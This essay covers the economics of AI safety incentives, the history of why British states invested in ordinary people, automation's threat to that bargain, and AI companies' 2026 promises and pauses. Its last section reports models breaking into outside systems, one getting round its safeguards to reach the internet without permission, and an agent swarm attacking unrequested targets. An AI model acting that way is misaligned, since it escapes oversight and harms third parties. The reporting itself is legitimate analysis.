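Some harms quickly hurt the seller too, which gives firms their own reason to be careful. In Tsoy's model of such a market, a provider first decides how much safety training to give its language model, then bargains with each business customer over the access fee. Customers can add more safety training before they compete for consumers. Errors cost the customer money through fines or lost reputation, and more training makes errors rarer.

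A customer that cuts its error costs can also win business from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when sales move from one member to another, which is why firms train more than would maximise their joint profit. The ratio between the two levels is

[(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β))

where m is the number of firms, γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, and β measures how quickly training reduces errors. With β at 1, two firms with fairly different products (γ = 0.5) do about 15 per cent more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. Five firms with similar products (γ = 0.8) do nearly twice as much.

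The firms may still do too little. Tsoy also calculates the level that would be best for the firms and consumers together. By that measure, the two firms do about 13 per cent too little and the five do about 9 per cent too much. Even this benchmark leaves out both the direct harm that errors do to consumers and everyone outside the market.

The provider can do far too little training. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, and its training carries over only moderately well to customers' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale), it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. Customers who do their own training make up the difference, so most of the loss is duplicated work. If they do none, a shortfall leaves the product less safe.

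If a regulator only moves existing liability from a provider's customers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and safety stays the same. New liability encourages training by making errors more expensive, but it also shrinks the profits that make training worthwhile. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the errors.

For minimum safety rules, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement with fines as large as necessary, which means that q is one and A never runs out. That may be a fair approximation for a chatbot that insults people, but it is a poor one for a disaster, which the model excludes.

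### Where reputation, insurance and liability stop working

Fear of losing its reputation can restrain a firm without a lawsuit. The spray-can boycott shows that this can protect people other than the firm's customers, since the people who stopped buying CFCs were no more exposed to the harm than anyone else. But those buyers could see which product to avoid and had cheap alternatives, whereas few people choose a refrigerator by its coolant. Somebody also has to notice the harm while the seller still has a reputation to lose, and leaded petrol was on sale for about 40 years before Patterson's measurements became public.

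Insurance can help with harms that are too large for one firm to pay for. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to check its clients' precautions and charge careless clients more. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it covered. If the firm in the worked example were fully insured and certain to be held liable, the $40 million precaution would lower a fair premium by $50 million, whatever the firm's assets.

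However, the firm would not choose to buy that policy. Without the precaution, full cover would cost $100 million, while a firm with $3 billion expects to pay only $30 million if uninsured. The government would have to make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold more assets. Shavell points out that an asset requirement would shut out some firms whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Insurance also doesn't change q. If victims can't show who hurt them, the insurer doesn't pay either, so it has no reason to demand care. Insurers also have limited assets, and they can't easily set a price for a disaster that has never happened.

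Liability is attractive because nobody in government needs to know which precaution is best. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. That advantage disappears when the harm arrives after the firm has closed or the evidence has gone, when it has thousands of possible sources, or when it exceeds everything the firm owns. Lead from passing cars presents all three problems, while carbon monoxide from a faulty heater presents none, because it acts quickly, comes from one source, and does damage the firm can pay for.

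Inspection before an accident avoids the problem of collecting damages, but the government has to know what to require. In 1838 it told steamboat inspectors to examine boilers, and many did so by eye, which revealed almost nothing. The water-pressure test required in 1852 could find a weak boiler before it killed anyone.

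## Why states came to invest in ordinary people

In 1800 the British state did little for the health, safety or schooling of ordinary people, and by 1914 it did a great deal. Historians disagree about why. The answer matters for later technologies because some of the likely causes would disappear if machines could replace workers and soldiers.

### Wages in industrial Britain

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as wages were starting to catch up.

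Both of the early figures are doubtful. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output by the same method and got 39 per cent. The 12 per cent rise in wages is Charles Feinstein's estimate, the lowest of four. The others are by Allen himself, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and Gregory Clark.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
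|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output. Allen thinks Clark's price index is faulty and notes that wages stalled for a time even in Clark's figures. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates.

Crafts doubts that employers took a growing share of national income. Allen finds that workers' share fell from about 60 per cent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, while the share going to profits doubled. Crafts finds that workers' share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of landlords. Both start from the same money wages, but Allen adjusts them for the prices of what workers bought, such as bread, and Crafts for the prices of what Britain made, such as cloth. If cloth halves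 in price and bread does not, a weaver on the same money wage can buy no more bread, yet the mill must sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Living standards can therefore stall without employers taking a larger share.

Some of the gain went abroad instead. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 per cent relative to the price of its imports. Foreign customers got cheaper cloth, but competition from it ruined many Indian weavers.

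Population growth also held wages down. Crafts estimates that in a pre-industrial economy, population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Britain's real wages rose by 12 per cent, which looks fairly good by comparison.

Not everybody benefited. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. Hand-loom weavers fared worst, because the power loom did their work and they had few other jobs to go to. Historians who disagree about average wages agree that hand-loom weavers' wages collapsed.

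### Smoke, height and early death

Wage figures leave out illness. Children who eat badly or are often ill grow up shorter, so height is a separate check on living standards. *Height, Weight, and Body Mass of the British Population Since 1820* confirms that average height and weight both fell in the middle of the 19th century, while real wages were rising.

Coal smoke was one cause of poor health. In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, Beach and Hanlon (2018) estimated how much coal each district's industries burned in the 1850s. Smoky districts might also have been poor or crowded, so Beach and Hanlon used wind patterns to separate the effect of smoke from that of living in an industrial town. A one-standard-deviation increase in coal use raised infant deaths by 6 to 8 per cent. Industrial coal explained about a third of the difference in death rates between town and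 country. Hanlon calculates that the growth of industrial coal use from 1851 to 1900 shortened life expectancy by at least 0.57 years.

The damage was still visible in the First World War. In *Atmospheric Pollution and Child Health in Late Nineteenth Century Britain*, Bailey, Hatton and Inwood (2016) traced soldiers born in the 1890s to their childhood homes in the 1901 census. Men from the smokiest districts were almost an inch shorter than men from the cleanest. The army was taking nearly anyone, so the sample is reasonably representative. According to IZA's *Why British men were ten centimeters shorter a century ago*, almost one in ten of the men was below the official minimum height of five feet three inches.

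It is less clear that industrial towns became deadlier. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that life expectancy in the largest towns fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s because councils there would not pay for sanitation. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, replies that their 1830s figure comes from Glasgow alone and their 1840s figure from Liverpool and Manchester. She finds that more children aged one to four did die from about 1830, but that this happened in villages too and lasted until about 1870. A more dangerous form of scarlet fever would explain that pattern better than poor sanitation in towns. Szreter and Mooney contested her findings, and she defended them in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*.

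Davenport makes a strong case that factory towns did not suffer a special crisis, but she doesn't claim that they were healthy. National life expectancy rose during the early decades of industrialisation, then stopped improving from around 1820 until the 1870s.

### When conditions improved

Real wages began to rise steadily around 1840. The main reforms came over the following 70 years, while the vote was spreading slowly.

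| Years | Reforms | Adult men with a vote in national elections |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–47 | Factory inspectors, limits on child labour, a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | About 17% |
| 1870–80 | More school places, compulsory attendance, stronger powers over water and sewers | About 33% |
| 1891–1911 | Free schooling, school meals, old-age pensions, health insurance | 55% or more |

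The dates rule out some simple explanations. Parliament passed the first effective factory laws when five men in six couldn't vote, so the laws can't have come from those men's votes. Wages started rising before most of the reforms, so the reforms can't have started the rise.

### Growth that needed workers

Allen explains the wage record without reference to politics. In his model, an invention has the same effect as adding workers. If a new machine lets one person do the work of 1.2, the country's existing factories, houses and roads have to serve a fifth more labour. Capital becomes scarce, so its owners earn more. Allen finds that the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late 18th century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the 19th. Owners saved and invested part of their profits until, after several decades, there was enough capital to match the new technology, and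 from then on higher productivity raised wages.

In the simulation, wages stagnate only when population growth coincides with a speed-up in technology and capital has not yet caught up. Removing population growth almost eliminates the pause in wages, because there are fewer new workers to equip out of savings. If technology does not speed up, there is no growth for anyone.

The model follows British history closely, but Allen chose some of its settings to match that history, and if Crafts is right about workers' share, there was less to explain. Growth also doesn't always raise wages. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States went flat again after the 1970s while output per worker kept growing.

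Higher wages also could not buy everything. A family could spend more on food, but it couldn't build a sewer for the street.

### Votes and the fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that ruling elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution. Giving money would have been simpler, but nobody could trust the payments to continue. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a successful revolt would be worth 50 to workers over ten years, and the rich offer them 10 this year. The rich pay only when workers can threaten revolt, which is about one year in ten, so workers can expect roughly 9 more over the following nine years. The total of 19 is less than 50, so they revolt. If they instead get the vote and can use it to secure 6 every year, they can expect 60 and have no reason to revolt.

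The 1832 Reform Act followed riots in the countryside and in Bristol, which is consistent with the idea that the threat of unrest led to reform. But the timing is weak evidence, because unrest was so frequent in 19th-century Britain that almost any reform came after some threat.

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, think most of the elite could have wanted reform even without a threat. Politicians who need only a few votes can win them with jobs and favours. When they need many thousands, favours become too expensive, and they compete by offering things everyone can use, such as clean water. A rich man without good connections may prefer that, partly because he too can catch cholera.

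Sanitation is a good test because it saved so many lives. *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900* (Chapman, 2017) compared investment and deaths in urban districts across England and Wales. Hull and Sunderland had about the same life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s, Hull was spending £6.60 a year per person on sanitation and similar works, compared with £3.20 in Sunderland, and life expectancy was three years higher in Hull.

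When each district is compared with itself over time, investment explains 22 to 25 per cent of the fall in the death rate across all the districts. That is probably too low, because councils had most reason to build where more people were dying, which makes investment look less useful than it was. Chapman therefore used each district's investment in one decade to predict its investment in the next, which raises the estimate to as much as 60 per cent. The higher figure assumes that earlier investment affected deaths only through later investment. But a competent council might also have enforced housing rules for decades, and the estimate would then include the effect of those rules. Reassuringly, investment had no detectable effect on deaths from violence or childbirth, which sewers should not prevent.

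More democracy did not always lead to more spending on infrastructure, however. *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure* (Chapman, 2018) studied an 1894 reform that introduced the secret ballot and gave each household one vote, where richer households had often had several. Towns spent less on infrastructure afterwards. Records from 1867 to 1900 show that spending rose as voting power shifted from the rich to the middle class, then fell after the share of men who could vote passed about half. Councils had to raise the money locally and could not legally provide welfare, so poor households were mainly choosing between better pipes and lower taxes, and many seem to have needed the money.

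So the middle-class vote explains sanitation better than the working-class vote does. Poorer voters had more to gain from national politics, where Parliament could tax the rich to pay for schools and pensions.

### Workers who could strike

For much of the wage pause, the law kept workers from bargaining together. Parliament banned most combinations of workers in 1799 and 1800 and lifted the ban in 1824. In 1812 it made breaking certain textile machines punishable by death. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for a share of productivity growth.

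Unions came too late to explain the first rise in wages, though. In 1892, half a century after wages began to rise, unions had only about 1.6 million members, and they had about 8 million by 1920. Mill workers had more success with hours. They campaigned for the ten-hour day and won it in 1847, with the help of allies in Parliament, including landowners who disliked mill owners.

The best measurements come from 20th-century America. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and Naidu, 2021) draws on opinion surveys covering about 980,000 people from 1936 onwards. Union households earned roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union households, even in decades when unions mainly recruited people with little education. Inequality also fell more in states where unions grew for reasons outside the local economy, such as the government's support for them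 during the Second World War, so unions seem to have made incomes more equal overall rather than merely taking money from other workers.

### Rivals who needed healthy soldiers

In the nuclear arms race, governments harmed their own people to keep up with a rival, but before nuclear weapons, the same kind of rivalry sometimes made them look after their people better. A state that expected to fight with a mass army needed recruits who could march and read orders, and workers who could pay for the war.

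Aghion, Persson and Rouzet (2012), in *Education and Military Rivalry*, found that governments tended to expand primary schooling when they faced a military rival. Their data covered a small group of countries over about 150 years and a much larger group since the Second World War. A government bent on modernising might both build schools and provoke its neighbours, so the researchers also used rivalries in the surrounding region, which a country's school policy is less likely to have caused, and the result held. Moves to democracy went with less investment in schools, although existing democracies responded more strongly to a threat than other states did.

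Prussia, which already had compulsory schooling, defeated France in 1870–71, and French politicians partly blamed their own schools. France made primary education free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882. In Britain, the minister who introduced the 1870 education law told Parliament that the country had to make up for its small population by educating its people. He also worried about industry, so his speech supports more than one explanation for why Britain invested in schooling.

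States may have wanted obedient people more than capable ones. Agustina Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, examined 109 countries over 200 years and found that in three-quarters of those that became democracies, most children had access to primary school before the transition. She emphasises rulers' wish to teach loyalty, which a foreign threat would strengthen but which can exist without one. Her findings support Aghion and colleagues' doubts that democracy caused schooling to spread, but her emphasis on loyalty makes it harder to tell why states provided schools, though children learned to read whatever the reason.

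British health policy shows the military motive more plainly. During the South African War of 1899–1902, the journalist Arnold White reported that the army in Manchester had found 8,000 of 11,000 volunteers unfit. Rejection rates were much lower nationally. In 1904, a government committee found no proof that the population was getting weaker, but it still recommended school meals and medical inspections, and Parliament acted on both within three years.

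Mass armies also led governments to tax the rich more heavily. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2016) traced taxation in 20 countries over two centuries. Governments raised taxes on the rich most when they conscripted large numbers of men, while widening the vote made little difference. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Governments had to raise money for war, and Scheve and Stasavage think the burden fell on the rich because others were already sending their sons to fight and people thought it fair that the wealthy should contribute too.

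A country can build a welfare state without a war. Germany began compulsory health insurance in peacetime in 1883, largely to draw workers away from socialism, and Sweden built one of the world's most generous welfare states after staying out of both world wars. War is also not a sensible way to get one, since the First World War alone killed about nine million soldiers. Still, fear of a rival sometimes narrowed the welfare gap, even though rivalry is usually expected to widen it.

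This military incentive lasted only while armies needed huge numbers of people. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways made such armies possible by moving and feeding millions of men, and that precision weapons later made mass armies less useful. A government that relies on missiles has less reason to care about its recruits' health.

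### Who chooses what machines do

Acemoglu and Johnson argue more generally in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology has no fixed direction. Employers can buy machines that replace workers, or machines that give workers new and more valuable things to do, and which kind inventors develop depends on who has the power to choose. Higher output per worker does not raise wages on its own. An employer pays for what one more worker would add, which may be nothing in a fully automatic factory, however much it makes. Wages rise if new technology creates tasks that need people, and if those people can bargain. On this view, reformers and unions pushed 19th-century industry in a better direction against resistance. Knowable Magazine reports that Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to act just as deliberately over AI, including by retraining workers.

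Many economists reply that the gains spread widely anyway. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created in the American economy since 1948. Competition passed most of the rest to customers through lower prices. Crafts adds that industrial Britain is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly cutting workers' share of income.

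Acemoglu and Johnson don't deny that wages eventually rose. An earlier draft of *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* quotes Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, who accept that wages came to reflect productivity but note that by many estimates this took longer than a working lifetime. A weaver who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 55 when wages began to rise steadily, around 1840. The long-run record can't settle what caused the rise, because voting rights, unions and schooling all expanded over the same decades. Allen's model shows that growth could have been enough to raise wages, but it doesn't explain why governments provided sewers or school meals.

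### If machines replace workers and soldiers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful institutions have invested in people largely because they needed them. States wanted taxes and soldiers, and companies wanted workers and customers. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, those who own it can get rich without needing anyone else, and they lose their main reason to pay for schools or hospitals. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that get most of their income from oil or minerals to do little for their citizens.

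*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone becomes greedy or that AI systems turn hostile. Economies and governments serve human needs partly because they run on human labour and decisions, which give people influence over them. A company that replaces its staff to keep up with a rival slightly reduces that influence, as does a ministry that lets software draft its rules. These losses can reinforce each other, because firms that no longer depend on people can use their money to change laws in their own favour. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take international coordination and extensive regulation.

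The British causes would weaken at different rates. In Allen's account, owners reinvested their profits and needed workers for the new machines. But if a robot can do a job for £5 an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than £5 for it, and the limit falls as robots get cheaper. A strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the workers. Governments with robot soldiers would have less use for fit recruits and less to fear from a revolt. The motive Lizzeri and Persico describe could survive, though, because a rich voter with no employees can still catch an infectious disease from a neighbour.

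Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the concentration of the world economy and the breakdown of democracy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. For this to happen, machines would have to replace nearly all work, including work where customers want a person, and there would have to be few owners. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs but can still vote might well interrupt that progress.

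### The comparison with oil

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and saved most of the state's income from them in a public fund. Norway's schools and hospitals are among the best in the world. One possible reply is that Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, since all men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. A reader in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove anything about institutions.

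Studies of many countries are more informative, but they disagree. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, traced countries back to 1800 and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether the profits from AI go to the state, to a few firms or to many shareholders.

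Norway is also an imperfect test of full automation, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Kuwait is a closer one, because its government gets most of its income from oil. It gives citizens free schooling, free health care and, very often, a job. Migrant workers, who outnumber citizens, get much less. A state can evidently be generous to people it does not need for revenue, but Kuwait mostly limits its generosity to citizens, which falls short of broad human welfare.

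Oman looks more like the British case. It had three schools in 1970, when a new sultan took power during a rebellion in the south. He spent oil money on schools, clinics and roads while he fought the rebels. A ruler with machines to put down rebellions would have had less reason to spend it this way.

### Rights without economic need

Governments already spend heavily on people they don't need. Britain began paying pensions in 1909 to poor people over 70, who were too old for most work and for military service. Most of the first recipients were women, who could not vote. Their families also benefited, since working sons who could vote no longer had to support them. Pensions are still a problem for Drago and Laine's argument, because voters seem to care about their parents and their own old age, and machines wouldn't change that.

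Supporting everyone would also take a smaller share of output. If AI raised output tenfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take a tenth of what the economy produced. The owners would need far less goodwill to agree to this, or everyone else far less power to force it, than they would today.

Property can protect people too. People who own shares in companies that replace workers with machines gain as shareholders, even if they lose their own jobs. But most of the world's people own few shares or none, so they have little or none of this protection. Governments could extend this protection through a public fund like Norway's, which would be easier while they still need their citizens' taxes and votes.

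Votes, pensions and property rights all depend on somebody enforcing the law against people who would gain by breaking it. Parliaments have often done this by refusing to approve taxes, but Kuwait's emir had oil income when he suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Soldiers can also refuse orders, and the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Machines built to obey their owner would carry out the order, so a country that relied on them instead of soldiers would need another way to stop illegal orders.

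## What AI developers have promised and what they have done

If machines replace workers and soldiers, ordinary people will depend more on how the machines' owners choose to behave. The leading AI companies have promised to be careful and to share the benefits. Promises are easy to make, so this section covers first what the companies spend, and then what they do when caution would put them behind their competitors.

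### Money, staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The pledge covered a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 per cent. Fortune reported in 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Both of its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. One of the two, Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

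The companies don't publish figures that would let an outsider work out what share goes to safety today. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, reducing them and informing the public about them, but he doesn't give a number. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company withholds as commercially sensitive. The company has some reason to hide its total computing power, since a rival could use the figure to guess when the next model will arrive, but a percentage for safety would reveal much less.

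A percentage would also need a definition of what counts. One company might count work that stops a chatbot from giving customers wrong answers, while another might count only work that protects people who aren't customers. The 5 per cent in Gan's model is an assumption, and there are no published accounts to check it against.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including some senior team leaders. These people would otherwise have made the models more capable, so moving them slows the company more than hiring newcomers would. But some of the work also protects Anthropic's own property. The company has fixed more than 18,000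 security flaws in its internal systems, and a thief who exploited one could have stolen an asset worth billions and endangered other people.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year; at $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years.

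Anthropic's share prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Under one agreement, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once the supplier has delivered all of it, so $200 million would cover about two days. The comparison is a little unfair because the computing power also serves customers whose work may benefit other people.

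Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge and choose good causes, their donations could narrow the welfare gap by far more than $200 million would. The pledge does little to narrow the safety gap, since the founders' shares are worth most if Anthropic outcompetes its rivals.

### Promises under pressure

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make its safeguards adequate. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and its new policy doesn't commit it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its rivals carried on.

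Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports him, because in it only a leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But rivals in the model also need a reason to expect restraint from each other, and a public pledge to stop was one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

Other developers have broken smaller promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul, and Google denied the accusation. Elon Musk's company xAI published its final safety policy in August 2025, three months after its own deadline. Neither company could have saved much money by being late, so it seems more likely that nobody in charge thought the documents mattered.

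The largest acts of restraint came in 2026, after AI models had broken into the computer systems of several outside organisations. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls a "real competitive cost". This second pause came after a model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

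Anthropic's delay to its next model is different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. The company postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some, but not all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If Anthropic's lead over its American rivals were three months, the six-week delay would equal nearly half of it.

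| Decision | Did it follow an incident? | Cost to the company | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | No | None, since it gained freedom to continue | Anyone who compared the two policies |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Yes | Development time | Mostly OpenAI's own staff |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Sales of a nearly finished product | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but only insiders saw the test results |
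| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | No, according to Amodei | At least six weeks of its lead, less what smaller projects recover | Anthropic, and perhaps the evaluators working inside it |

OpenAI gave up time and sales, but it might have lost more by carrying on if another model had escaped. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence that it puts outsiders first, though they show that it will stop when the danger is plain. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its motives but harder to verify. Its models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so the company also had reasons to worry about its reputation. It announced the delay after collecting $81 billion from new shareholders. Announcing it before the sale would have been a harder test, because investors could have offered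 less.

An earlier dispute is easier to judge because outsiders could see both Anthropic's refusal and its consequences for the company. The same week it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using the company's products. Many of the people the refusal protected had never bought anything from Anthropic.

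### What the companies say they want

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Industry and governments might then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, though they did not ask for a pause.

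Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The statement is good evidence that insiders see the trap that race models describe, but weaker evidence that they will escape it. Employees took little risk by signing, since their bosses signed too. An executive who blames competition for his company's speed may be right, but the claim is also a convenient excuse.

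Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

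Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he saw no use for the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, as some bank supervisors work inside banks, with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states such as China. Evaluators come first because the other steps depend on someone being able to check compliance.

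Anthropic committed to the first step and by October had let in a team from METR, which will publish its findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks companies have given less access than they promised, partly because they still want to protect their intellectual property.

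In Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. A single company that abandons a voluntary commitment can endanger the public, he argues, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He proposed five rules, and Anthropic has gone some way towards each:

| Proposed rule | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release | Has begun to assess its own training and internal use |
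| Government or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block dangerous ones | Outside evaluators report on risks, but Anthropic decides |
| Independent evaluators work inside each company | Began in October 2026 |
| A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve its successors | Is trying a 14-day wait |
| Regulators can stop training or deployment if safeguards lag behind capabilities | Delayed pre-training by its own choice |

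If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four models a year, however fast the models work, while a 14-day wait allows 26. If a new generation now takes about four months, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and the 90-day wait by 74 per cent. The actual delay would be smaller, because people and older models keep working during the wait. Anthropic's experiment would therefore slow the company only a little today, but the rule it wants for everyone could hold back a runaway process.

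Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to evade them, since it can satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. He also questions Amodei's claim that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If Amodei objects only because China might continue, a pause that bound every country would remove his objection. If he would oppose that pause too, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds little argument in Amodei's essay for that confidence, or for the promise that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong, and then stop.

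OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI can surpass people in intelligence, because even a system that follows instructions perfectly could become too complex for anyone to control. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what a model is doing. Common standards would stop careful companies from losing out to hasty ones. OpenAI complains that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

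To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, although rivals could learn from the figures. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

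Perplexity is a poor measure for comparing AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting the next word than quite small language models, which were far from superintelligent. Later training can also make a model far better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer could stay under a perplexity limit and still build something dangerous, so the proposal would depend mostly on its other tests, which OpenAI has yet to settle. Altman describes the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

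### The race to the top

Anthropic says it builds powerful AI partly to make other companies' AI safer. If several companies will build it whatever Anthropic does, staying out would leave Anthropic little influence over how they do so. As a leading developer, it can publish safety methods for others to copy, attract researchers who care about safety, and show governments that a rule is practical by following it first. Because its example could make every developer's models safer while it remains only one competitor among several, Anthropic could lower the total risk even though its own models add some. Amodei says this approach works best if Anthropic is among the leading developers.

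Some events fit the theory. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its November 2023 AI summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Anthropic's promise on evaluators is a clearer case, because Altman matched it the same day, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports.

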